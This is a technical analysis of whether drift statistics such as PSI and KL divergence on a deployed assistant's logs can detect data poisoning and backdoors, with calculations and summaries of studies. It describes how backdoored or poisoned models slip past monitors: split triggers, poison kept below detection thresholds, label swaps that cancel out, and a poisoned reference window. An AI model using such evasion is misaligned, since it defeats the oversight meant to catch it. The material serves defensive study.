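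More recent studies of other backdoors also found little difference when the trigger was absent. *BadEngram* (2026) tested clean and backdoored versions of a model on 100 factual questions. The clean version answered 87% correctly and the backdoored version 84%, a gap well within chance for so few questions. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The backdoors in that study produced the attacker's output on 87–100% of prompts with the trigger, and on at most 4% without it in all but one setting. The exception was 18%, for a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers. The paper attributes this rate to the model's tendency to give such answers regardless of the backdoor.

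Ordinary requests can trigger a backdoor even if the attacker never uses it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) sent 5,000 ordinary requests to agents with a backdoor that leaks users' data. About 1% set off the backdoor when the trigger was a single word, and at most 0.3% did when it was two words or more. At 0.3%, a log of a million requests would contain 3,000 affected answers, although a support company's customers might use the trigger words more or less often than the test requests. The agents' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%.

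Models with equal test scores can still produce different logs, because the training that installs a backdoor can change a model in other ways. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, once with 100 poisoned examples among them and once with none. They then sent the models harmless requests that sound harmful. The original model refused 6% of these, the clean fine-tune 29% and the poisoned one 39%. With about 100 questions per test, the gap between 29% and 39% could be chance. The refusal rate would have jumped in either case, mostly because of the fine-tuning itself. "No change" in the table above therefore means no change beyond what a clean update would cause.

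### A backdoor in use

When someone sends the trigger, the log contains the trigger in the request and the attacker's chosen behaviour in the answer. Some of these behaviours are easy to count. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless backdoor in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. A team that sorts answers by language would count each of these answers as French. The capital-city backdoor instead replaces one short, fluent answer with another, so length, language, topic and refusal rate stay about the same.

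Triggers can be inconspicuous too. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors triggered by short strings spread over a conversation, so a monitor that checks each request separately never checks the whole trigger at once. It also mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model. At the support company, such a backdoor could become active after an ordinary monthly update, with nothing unusual in the requests.

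Models that work on tables, such as those banks use for loans, have a similar problem. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in several such models, and accuracy on clean data stayed very close to that of unpoisoned models. Some of their triggers set three columns to their most common values, a combination that no clean record had. A PSI calculated separately for each column would reflect only a small increase in a bin that was already large.

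The attacker also decides how often to use the backdoor. If a single triggered request achieves the aim, the log may contain no other triggered requests.

### Wrong answers on one topic

A targeted attack without a trigger changes only the answers on the attacker's chosen topic. The requests stay the same, because customers ask what they would have asked anyway.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models to give bad advice based on patients' hospital notes. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers, but for 20.4% after fine-tuning on answers that discouraged vaccination. In a second task, dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% of recommendations to 60.2%.

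The poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on general tests of medical knowledge, even though Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on nothing but poisoned answers. The model that discouraged vaccination scored 2 to 4 points lower than its clean counterpart on three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues regard this effect as minor, although one of the drops, from 73.6% to 69.9%, is too large to be chance. The model that recommended unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three.

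A monitor that counted vaccine recommendations would catch the attack. The recommendation rate fell from 99.5% to 20.4%, which gives a PSI of 5.3 for the split between "recommended" and "not recommended", about twenty times the upper cut-off in Lewis's rule. A monitor of topics or lengths would probably miss the attack. The team therefore has to choose what to count before the attack, without knowing which topic the attacker will pick. A high PSI also doesn't prove poisoning, because clean fine-tuning had raised the recommendation rate from 88.1% to 99.5%, which by itself gives a PSI of 0.38, also above the cut-off.

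Wrong answers about a warranty may not affect the ratings much either. Customers wrongly told they have no claim may believe it, and others may give a correct refusal a thumbs-down because they are annoyed.

Hillel and colleagues also found that putting false claims directly into feedback data changed the model's answers on one topic but barely changed its general performance. The model chose the false claims in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a general knowledge test only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. In another experiment, adding ordinary feedback had a slight but measurable effect on general performance, while adding poisoned feedback had no measurable effect.

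Targeted poisoning changes the assistant's answers while the right answers stay the same, which is the reverse of concept drift. Neither has to change the distribution of requests, p(x). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector without access to the right outputs can find only changes that involve the inputs. The company's log also contains the assistant's answers, so its monitor has some chance of detecting a targeted attack, provided the bins separate the old answers from the new ones.

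### A model that gets worse at everything

Drift monitoring is much more likely to detect an availability attack. If answers of every kind get worse, their length, language and refusal rate may all shift, and customers who get no useful answer will ask again or leave a thumbs-down. Suppose customers normally leave 50,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down ratings a month. If half of the 60,000 ratings became thumbs-down, PSI on the ratings would be 0.54, more than twice the upper cut-off.

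Accuracy tests usually expose such attacks, but they require the right answers, which the log does not contain. The company would have to rely on ratings instead, which are an imperfect substitute. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, did well in a trial that OpenAI judged partly by users' ratings. An attack that made answers wrong but kept them fluent, polite and about as long as before would be harder to detect than one that produced gibberish.

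NIST (2025) notes that preventing these attacks in training may be better than detecting them in testing or deployment. By the time the log changes, the company has paid for the training and customers have received the bad answers.

### A flood of false ratings

False ratings enter the log as soon as the attacker submits them, before the company trains on them. This is the only one of the five cases where an alarm from the log could prevent the poisoning.

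In one simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a chatbot with 2,443 votes needed 1,246 false votes to rise 50 places, which would make about a third of its votes false. The attacker needed about 80,000 conversations to cast those votes, presumably because the chatbot was seldom one of the two that answered. Monitoring requests might therefore reveal the attack sooner than monitoring votes.

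PSI also depends on whether the false ratings are positive or negative. If an attacker added 30,000 false thumbs-down to the company's usual 60,000 ratings, PSI would be 0.39. If the attacker added 30,000 false thumbs-up, PSI would be only 0.03, because most ratings are already positive and PSI compares shares, not totals. The false thumbs-up are more dangerous for the training data, because the company fine-tunes on answers with a thumbs-up. Counting the ratings would reveal either attack, because the total would rise by half.

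The attacker's requests may stand out too. Hillel and colleagues asked for a random choice between two statements, which few customers would ask of a support assistant. If the team has a bin for texts far from every known topic, such requests could collect there. However, an attacker with a narrow aim does not need many ratings, since the warranty attack described earlier needed just 251.

### Changes that cancel out

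A large change can leave PSI at exactly 0 if it moves equal numbers of records in opposite directions. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on 10,000 correctly labeled transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. An attacker then relabels 500 fraudulent transactions as legitimate and 500 legitimate ones as fraud.

| | Labeled fraud | Labeled legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really fraud | 1,000 → 500 | 0 → 500 | 1,000 |
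| Really legitimate | 0 → 500 | 9,000 → 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Fraud makes up 10% of the labels before and after the attack, so PSI on the labels is 0. The attacker did not change the transactions themselves, so PSI on their amounts, countries and other inputs is also 0. Yet one label in ten is now wrong, and half of all fraud is labeled legitimate. Even running the monitor on the training data would not reveal this attack. If the detector learns to reproduce these labels on similar transactions, PSI on its decisions in the log will also be 0.

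The swap leaves both marginal distributions the same, as in the earlier example of router and phone requests. For a joint distribution, KL divergence splits into two terms:

KL(A(x, y)‖E(x, y)) = KL(A(x)‖E(x)) + Σ A(x) · KL(A(y | x)‖E(y | x)).

The first term measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the average change in the labels for a given input. In the fraud example, the first term is 0 and the second is the whole change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, warn that drift can consist only of a change in the correlations among several features, which people can hardly see without a machine's help.

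The bank could bin its records by country and label together. This would reveal the swap if, for example, most of the fraud relabeled as legitimate came from one country, but not if the attacker's changes also balanced within each country. Each additional feature would also multiply the number of bins.

Changes to ratings can cancel out in the same way. Suppose customers rate 600 warranty answers in a month, and someone with access to the stored ratings changes 160 of them.

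| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 → 400 | 20 → 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 20 → 100 | 80 → 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 600 |

The totals stay at 500 and 100, so PSI on the ratings is 0. But the company fine-tunes on the answers with a thumbs-up, and the share of those that are wrong has risen from 4% to 20%. To detect this, the company would need to know which answers are right, and if it knew that, it would have little need for the ratings.

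If ordinary customers added the false ratings instead, the number of ratings would rise, but PSI would still be 0 as long as the false ratings had the same proportion of thumbs-up as the honest ones.

### A reference window that already contains the poison

If the poisoning happened before the reference window, both sides of the comparison contain its effects. Suppose the support company built its assistant on a model that someone had poisoned in pretraining, and 20% of the assistant's answers about one warranty have been wrong since launch. If the company uses the first month as its reference window, every later month will have the same share of wrong answers, so they will add nothing to PSI. The company has no clean log to compare against, because the model was poisoned before the assistant launched.

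*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance industry, notes that an attacker can add a backdoor either when a company first trains a model or when it later updates it. In the second case, a log from before the update would be a clean reference, and the type of window determines how long the company keeps using it.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) distinguishes fixed, sliding and growing reference windows. Suppose a poisoned update at the end of May changes the assistant's answers. Comparison with a fixed window from January would show the difference in June and every later month. Comparison with a sliding window that covers the previous month would show it only in June, because June becomes the reference in July.

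A growing window includes all earlier months, so it absorbs the poison gradually. Let C be a bin's share in a clean month and P its share in a poisoned one. If the window contains m clean months and k poisoned ones of equal size, the difference between the current month and the reference is

P − (m · C + k · P) / (m + k) = (m / (m + k)) · (P − C).

PSI is roughly proportional to the square of this difference, so when the window contains six clean months and six poisoned ones, PSI is about a quarter of its value in the first poisoned month.

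A fixed window is therefore the best of the three for poison that arrives after launch, although ordinary changes accumulate in it too. A different statistic would not solve the problem. Hinder and colleagues prove that a detector that compares two windows detects nothing if their average distributions are equal, whatever distance measure it uses. For the same reason, a monthly comparison misses changes that average out within the month.

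The training data is an especially risky baseline here, although AWS recommends it. If the fine-tuning set contains wrong warranty answers and the assistant has learned them well, its log will resemble the baseline more closely than a clean assistant's log would. PSI is also symmetric, so removing the poison changes the index as much as adding it would have. A company that corrects the wrong answers could therefore get its first alarm in the month after the correction.

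## How large a poisoned share must be before the index moves

Even when poisoning changes the log, the change may be too small for PSI or KL divergence to detect. Whether they detect it depends on the poisoned share ε, how the poisoned records fall into the monitor's bins, and how many records the team compares.

### Why the index depends on the square of the share

Let eᵢ be the share of bin i in the reference window and qᵢ its share among the poisoned records. If the honest records are still distributed like the reference, the current data is a mixture:

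aᵢ = (1 − ε) · eᵢ + ε · qᵢ, so aᵢ − eᵢ = ε · (qᵢ − eᵢ).

For small changes, PSI is approximately Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ. Substituting the mixture gives

PSI ≈ ε² · D, where D = Σ (qᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ.

D measures how much the distribution of poisoned records differs from the reference, and it does not depend on the number of poisoned records. KL divergence in either direction is about half the index, or ε² · D / 2.

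The square appears because PSI multiplies the change in each bin's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one. Halving the poison halves both factors, so the index falls to a quarter of what it was. Switching to another divergence does not help, because *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that a family of measures, including KL divergence and PSI, all shrink with ε² and differ only by a constant factor.

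Suppose the monitor has ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference data, and every poisoned record falls into the same bin. Then

D = 0.9² / 0.1 + 9 · (0.1² / 0.1) = 8.1 + 0.9 = 9,

and PSI is about 9ε². A poisoned share of 1% gives about 0.0009, less than a hundredth of Lewis's first cut-off of 0.1. For larger shares the approximation is too generous, but the exact formula is short:

PSI = 0.9ε · ln((1 + 9ε) / (1 − ε)).

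By this formula, PSI reaches 0.1 when about 12.5% of the records are poisoned and 0.25 when about 21% are. In the support company's log of a million requests, that means about 125,000 and 210,000 poisoned records.

Poison is easier to detect when it is all in one bin. D falls from 9 to 4 if the attacker spreads the poison evenly over two of the ten bins, and to 1 if they spread it evenly over five.

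The mixture formula applies when an attacker adds records to honest traffic. A poisoned model instead changes some of its answers, so PSI also depends on which bins the original answers were in. If all the changed answers move from one bin to another, PSI is about 20ε² and reaches 0.1 when 6.5% of all answers have changed. That is roughly half the share needed when an attacker adds records, but it is still 65,000 answers a month.

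Most of the preference attacks described earlier poisoned a far smaller share. Poisoning 5% of the company's 50,000 fine-tuning answers, all on one of ten equally common topics, would give a PSI of 0.019 on the fine-tuning set. The same 2,500 records are only 0.25% of the log, where the PSI would be about 0.00006. The attack without a trigger, which poisoned 25% of the data, would give a PSI of 0.33 on the fine-tuning set, enough to set off the alarm, but only 0.0013 on the log.

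### What a calibrated test can find

The company could instead use a calibrated test, with a lower cut-off that the index would exceed by chance 5% of the time. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, warns that this cut-off must also account for sampling error in the reference window. With five bins and two samples of equal size, treating the reference shares as exact raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.

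A test also needs enough records to detect a real change most of the time, and 80% is a common target. With n records on each side, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

λ = (n / 2) · ε² · D.

For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, λ has to be about 15.65 to give an 80% chance of detection. With all the poison in one bin, D is 9, so

n ≈ 2 · 15.65 / (9ε²) ≈ 3.5 / ε².

| Poisoned share | Records needed on each side | Poisoned records among them |
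|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,000 | 350 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 million | 3,500 |
| 0.01% | 350 million | 35,000 |
| 0.00016% | 1.4 trillion | 2.2 million |

The last share is the fraction of their largest model's training tokens that Souly and colleagues reported for 250 poisoned documents. It describes a training corpus, so no team would find it in an inference log. The figure of 1.4 trillion shows only the scale of the problem, because tokens in the same document depend on each other and are not independent records. That figure is about five times the 260 billion tokens in the corpus, and the test would need a clean reference of the same size.

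With a million records on each side, the company could detect a poisoned share of about 0.19%, or 1,900 records. The attacker who sent 1,000 requests in the first example would set off the alarm about one time in four. The 251 false ratings in the warranty attack would set it off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than chance. These figures assume that nothing else changes from month to month, which is unrealistic.

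The same formula can be written for a number of poisoned records, k, instead of a share. Since k = εn, the number needed for detection is

k ≈ 1.9 · √n.

Every clean record added to the data therefore makes the attack slightly harder to detect. This favors the attacker, because the number of poisoned records a backdoor needs stays nearly constant as the data grows. By this formula, 250 poisoned records are detectable in a data set of up to about 18,000 records but not in a larger one.

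The company would therefore do better to test its 50,000 fine-tuning answers than its log, if it has a clean earlier set to compare them with. The test could detect poisoning there from about 420 poisoned answers, compared with 1,900 in the log. The attacker's 1,000 thumbs-up would make up 2% of the fine-tuning set, and the test would almost certainly detect them.

A better statistic could lower these numbers, but only to a point. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the best possible test between two distributions that are both known exactly. The number of records it needs is, up to a constant factor, 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance,

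H² = Σ (√aᵢ − √eᵢ)².

When the poisoned share ε is small, H² is about ε² · D / 4, so even the best test of these bins needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε². For a 1% share, knowing in advance which of the ten bins to watch would reduce that number from about 35,000 to 17,000 records on each side. For a 0.1% share, the test would still need 1.7 million records on each side, even with that knowledge.

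A fixed reference window limits how small a poisoned share the index can detect, however long monitoring continues. The noise depends on 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of current records and m the number of reference records, so it never falls below 1/m. In the ten-bin example, detecting a 1% share requires at least 17,000 reference records, even with unlimited current data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a similar limit for any test that controls false alarms whatever the data's distribution. With a fixed reference sample, such a test cannot be guaranteed to detect even a simple shift in the average, however long it runs.

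### When the poison lands in a nearly empty bin

The monitor detects poisoned records much more easily when they fall into a bin that was almost empty in the reference window. Even a small amount of poison multiplies that bin's share many times, so the ε² approximation no longer applies. The logarithm of the ratio between the bin's current and reference shares is already large and changes slowly, so PSI grows almost in proportion to ε.

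| Bin's share in the reference | Poisoned share for PSI of 0.1 | Poisoned share for PSI of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.0001% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

So in the monitor's best case, a poisoned share of 1% to 2% reaches the first cut-off.

Even in this case PSI makes poor use of the information. Suppose the company's assistant gives a million answers a month, normally 100 of them in French, and a backdoor makes it switch to French, as in the Gaperon-8B example. PSI would reach 0.1 only after about 19,000 extra French answers. Directly comparing this month's count with last month's, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, would detect an increase of about 45 answers, or 0.0045% of the log, 80% of the time.

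The comparison works only if the team already counts answers by language. Sorting records into bins can never increase the divergence between two distributions. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) states this rule, the data-processing inequality, for the same family of measures. But sorting can easily reduce the divergence. If the team sorts its log by topic, it counts French answers about refunds together with English ones, and the change disappears from the index.

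A team that does not know what to look for can test many features at once. Suppose it counts 100,000 different words and applies the Bonferroni correction to the 5% false-alarm rate. A word that normally appears in 100 records a month would then need about 100 extra appearances to raise an alarm, compared with 45 if it were the only word tested. This is a surprisingly small increase for testing so many words. But it helps only against poison that shows up as a rare word, not against a trigger made of common words or a wrong answer about a warranty.

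Statisticians have studied how to detect a few unusual records among many ordinary ones. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that the limit of detection depends on how extreme the likelihood ratio becomes, meaning how much more probable the most informative records are under the mixture than under ordinary data. They also show that higher criticism, which tests whether the data contains more extreme values than chance would produce, reaches this limit for a broad class of problems even when the share and distribution of the unusual records are unknown. However, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* cautions that close to the limit the required samples "can become enormous". The method also needs a score that makes the poisoned records extreme, so the team still has to choose a suitable feature.

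The poisoned part of the 250 documents was a trigger followed by random tokens, which are rare in ordinary text. A test that counted documents with long runs of random tokens could therefore work without trillions of tokens of data, because the count would include very few clean documents. The team would not have such an easy feature to count if the backdoor produced fluent text.

### Detection rates in experiments

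Researchers have measured how often drift detectors flag a change, but mostly after altering a larger share of the data than an attacker needs to. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in two standard test sets, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a class, and then tried to detect the change.

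Their best method used an image classifier trained on the original data. It compared the probabilities the classifier gave each class before and after the change, using a separate test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected a change, averaged over all kinds of alteration.

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
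| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

By the ten-bin calculation, fewer than 500 records on each side should reveal a 10% share 80% of the time. With 10,000 images from the altered set, the best method in the experiment detected the change only 66% of the time on average, because the alterations did not all fall neatly into one bin. That average also includes very faint noise, which the method detected only 10% of the time at that sample size, although it detected strong noise every time.

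Rabanser and colleagues conclude that a 10% share is hard to detect and suggest looking for individual outliers instead. They also say that their methods are not a defence against worst-case attacks. When a method reduces each image to a few numbers, many different images get the same numbers, so an attacker could in principle change the images without changing the numbers the test compares.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. With noise in every image, a test that compared pixels one by one typically detected the change with 50 or more images. It needed 200 when half the images had noise and 10,000 when 10% did. When they rotated, shifted or enlarged 10% of the images instead, none of their three main tests typically detected the change at any sample size they tried.

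They then used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial yes-or-no label to every row, left the other columns unchanged, and changed the labeling rule partway through. Each test compared consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows with a reference, which had 100,000 rows for the two most useful tests.

The best test was a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which converts each row into many numerical features and compares their averages. In the four scenarios with strong changes, the new rule altered 5.2% to 10.3% of all labels, and the test flagged 80% of the affected blocks on average, with false alarms in 3.2% of the others. In the four scenarios with weak changes, which altered 0.29% to 0.57% of all labels, it flagged none. The second-best test flagged 10% to 17% of the affected blocks, not much above its false-alarm rate.

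These percentages understate how much of each affected block had changed, because they are calculated over all blocks, including the untouched ones. By the paper's formula, a block where the new rule fully applied had about 26% of its labels changed in the strong scenarios and 1.4% in the weak ones. The MMD test therefore missed a change to 1.4% of labels in blocks of 2.75 million rows.

A simpler test might have found the weak change, which would raise the share of "yes" labels from 22% to about 22.6%. With a reference of 100,000 rows, that increase is more than four standard errors, if the rows are independent and the reference is typical. The MMD test compared 11 columns together, and its alarm threshold came largely from a single untouched block whose value was about 20 times the average. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once, did not test changes between the weak and strong ones,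 and do not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

Results for the same kind of test can vary widely. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* shifted the ages in a table of personal data by up to 20 years. MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing, a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones detected the change on at most 46% of days, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached 90%. The change affected only one of 14 columns, which suits the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because it compares one column at a time. A change in how columns relate to each other would favour MMD.

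A drift test can miss a change in a small sample even when all the data has been replaced. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and monitored them on another. Detection generally improved as each comparison included more images. One test did well even with the fewest images, but another, based on the Hellinger distance, rarely detected the change until it had many more.

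These experiments altered the monitored data directly, whereas poisoned training data must first change the model's answers. *CANARY* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data with 1% to 20% of examples contaminated. Checking the models' answers gave no signal below 7.5% contamination, although checking their internal activity detected contamination at 1%. A monitor that counts only answers could therefore have nothing to detect at the lower shares, however many answers the team logged.

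## Whether an alarm points to poisoning or to ordinary drift

Suppose PSI rises above the cut-off one month at the support company. The alarm is evidence of poisoning only if an attack is more likely to set it off than ordinary drift is.

### The same numbers from two causes

PSI and KL divergence depend only on the bin shares in the reference window and in the current data. In the router example, router questions rose from 2% to 15% of requests, which gave a PSI of about 0.28. Customers who had just bought a router could cause this rise by sending about 153,000 extra questions on top of the usual million requests, and so could an attacker's accounts. The bin shares would be identical in both cases, so PSI would be too, and router questions would account for most of it. A cut-off of 0.25 would raise an alarm in both cases, and a cut-off of 0.3 would raise one in neither.

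Using another statistic does not help if it also compares only the two sets of records, as Jensen–Shannon divergence, maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones all do. If the customers' requests and the attacker's follow the same distribution, any such test is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases, so an alarm does not change the probability of an attack.

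The same problem affects ratings. When the company shortened its return period, customers who were wrongly told they could return something after three weeks might have started giving that answer a thumbs-down, lowering its approval from, say, 90% to 40%. An attacker who wanted the assistant to stop giving a correct answer could cause the same fall with false ratings.

This argument shows only that an attack can look like ordinary drift. Many attackers may not bother to imitate drift, or may not know what it looks like at a particular company. If attacks usually left a pattern that honest changes rarely leave, a team could look for it. But learning the pattern would require many recorded attacks, and NIST's taxonomy lists only three.

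*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) simulates data streams with structural causal models, sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Changes to different parts of a model left distinct patterns in the data and in a classifier's predictions. A team might therefore be able to tell a change in what customers ask from a change in how they rate answers. That would narrow down the cause of an alarm, but it would not show who was responsible, since customers and attackers can both change the ratings.

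### Information that could settle the question

The argument no longer holds if the team compares something besides the two distributions. Correct labels are one possibility, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting concept drift typically requires them. At the support company, an employee could check 200 warranty answers against the written policy. If the policy is the same as last month but the answers are different, the change is in the model, not in customers' needs. The employee's judgement is useful because, unlike customers' ratings, it cannot be written by an attacker.

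Even correct labels may not show whether someone corrupted the data on purpose. A model can give wrong answers because a contractor misread the policy when writing the fine-tuning examples. The labels would show that the training data needs attention, but someone would still have to find out where the bad examples came from.

Records of who sent what can help more directly. The 153,000 router questions might come from 100,000 customers who each bought a router, or from 300 accounts that all opened last week. PSI on topics is the same in both cases, but the joint distribution of topic and account age is very different. Provenance records can help in the same way with data from outside the log. Account records do not give certainty either, because an attacker with many old accounts would be harder to spot this way.

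The company also knows when it launched the router, changed the return policy and released each version of the assistant. If router questions jump on the day of the launch, the launch is the obvious explanation. A jump without a known event is more suspicious. However, some events that affect customers, such as a competitor's outage, happen outside the company, and companies rarely know about all of them.

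Most of this information is probably already in the company's records. PSI omits it because it summarizes the month's data only as the share in each bin, so investigating an alarm mostly means retrieving the information from those records.

### Abrupt and gradual change

A simpler test would be the rule of thumb in May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The agencies reason that drift ordinarily begins with small performance losses that grow over time, while attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

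The guidance's examples of drift do not fit this rule well. In one, a data field changes from miles to kilometres. Suppose a delivery company's model uses trip length, which follows an exponential distribution, with many short trips and few long ones. PSI is calculated over ten bins that each held 10% of the reference data. When the unit changes, every number grows by 61% overnight and PSI jumps to about 0.19, high enough to call for an investigation under Lewis's rule, although the trips are no longer than before.

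The company merger in the guidance can also change who opens which files from one week to the next. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of a sensor that suddenly breaks, so the rest of the system has to adapt.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model in use in cancer care whose PSI was acceptable in most weeks of a 77-day trial but spiked when the feed from the electronic health records failed. The number of predictions also fell sharply for two weeks. Small samples raise PSI by chance, so some of the spike may have been noise. A chart of the number of predictions showed the fault more directly than PSI did.

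*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US Veterans Health Administration, separately measured two kinds of change that involved no attacker. The first was slow change in medical practice in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second was the sudden shock at the start of the pandemic.

Attacks can be gradual as well as abrupt. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) warn in *Online AutoML* that a model that learns continuously can absorb false records before anyone notices if an attacker adds them bit by bit.

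A jump in the log on the day of a release does not show whether the training data was poisoned. Poison in a fine-tuning set tends to cause an abrupt change, because it affects the log only once the company releases the retrained model. But a clean update causes an equally abrupt change, as in the vaccine experiment by Yang and colleagues.

The rule may still be useful for deciding what to investigate first, since a sudden change can quickly do a lot of damage whatever its cause. Using it to test for poisoning would require evidence that attacks are abrupt much more often than ordinary drift is. The agencies give no figures for how often either is abrupt.

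### A drift detector designed to resist poisoning

In their 2020 paper criticizing existing drift detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk described two kinds of attack on a model that learns from a continuous stream of data. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted records, for example with wrong labels. They wrote that these records should not set off a false alarm but can interfere with the model adapting to real drift. In a concept-based attack, the false records are consistent with each other and look like a plausible new distribution. This can cause a false alarm and make the model adapt to the attacker's data, or prevent it from adapting to a real change.

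Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and then rebuild them. A record that resembles the earlier data is easy to rebuild, so a large error suggests that something has changed. For a record with features xᵢ and class label y, the reconstruction error is

R = √(Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ (yₖ − ỹₖ)²).

Here x̃ᵢ are the rebuilt features, yₖ is 1 for the record's class and 0 for all others, and ỹₖ is the network's estimate of yₖ. The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a line to the recent averages to find their trend. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps predict another. If the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next, the detector signals drift.

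Two additions protect the network from poisoned records. One limits how much records with extreme errors can affect its training. The other models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams with 1 million to 9.6 million records each. Six were artificial, and six came from real applications such as particle physics, protein structure and network security. For the instance-based attacks, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records. They compared the new detector with five existing ones, each paired with the same type of classifier.

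The new detector did best on every stream. With 25% of the labels wrong, its classifier's accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, while the classifiers paired with the other detectors often approached random guessing. On the paper's robustness score, the new detector averaged 0.82 across the 12 streams for instance-based attacks and 0.75 for concept-based ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best existing detector.

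The scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines them as the share of performance lost to poisoning, (M₀ − M) / M₀, where M₀ is performance on clean data and M is performance on poisoned data. A higher score should therefore be worse, yet the paper ranks higher scores as better. The formula for combining several levels of poisoning also divides by the number of levels twice, so with five levels no score could exceed 0.2. The description of the accuracy results supports the ranking, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

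In a further experiment, the detector did only slightly better than existing detectors when both protections were switched off. Limiting the effect of extreme records helped more against instance-based attacks, and the noise model helped more against concept-based attacks. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from ignoring suspicious records, and much less from the neural network.

The detector can ignore suspicious records without identifying the cause of an alarm. It reports only drift or no drift, and Korycki and Krawczyk judged it by how accurate the classifier remained. They did not test whether it could distinguish malicious changes from honest ones. They also assumed that poisoned records usually make up a small part of the stream, while real drift becomes more common over time. Their concept-based attacks fit this assumption, since 100 groups of 250 records are only 25,000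 records in a stream of at least a million.

An honest change can be small too. If the support company opened a shop in a new country and customers there sent 2% of the requests, their records would also differ from the majority. A detector that treats small, unusual groups as corruption might ignore these records, and the assistant would be slow to learn how to help those customers. The experiments show that the detector resists limited contamination, which is valuable for a model that keeps learning, but they don't show that it can tell a small attack from a small honest change.

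The detector also had correct labels, which an inference log lacks. When only 5% to 30% of the records had labels, its average score for concept-based attacks fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

In a follow-up from October 2026, Nwokoye and colleagues used network traffic from connected devices to train five classifiers that learn from each record as it arrives. They poisoned the training data by changing labels or adding noise to the features, then ran existing drift detectors on the classifiers' output. EDDM, which measures the distance between a classifier's errors, raised the most alarms. The table shows EDDM's alarms for a single decision tree and for a classifier that combines many trees, with each classifier's accuracy in brackets.

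| Classifier and attack | No poison | 40% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, wrong labels | 13 (94%) | 13 (94%) | 10 (6%) |
| Combined trees, wrong labels | 0 (90%) | 15 (19%) | 10 (6%) |
| Combined trees, added noise | 0 (89%) | 24 (61%) | 0 (94%) |

For the single tree, the detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 with 40% of the labels wrong. The tree's accuracy and precision are what one would get by assigning every record to the largest class, and changing 40% of the labels did not alter that, which helps explain why the counts are equal. For a security team, the 13 alarms on clean data are false alarms, because there was no attack.

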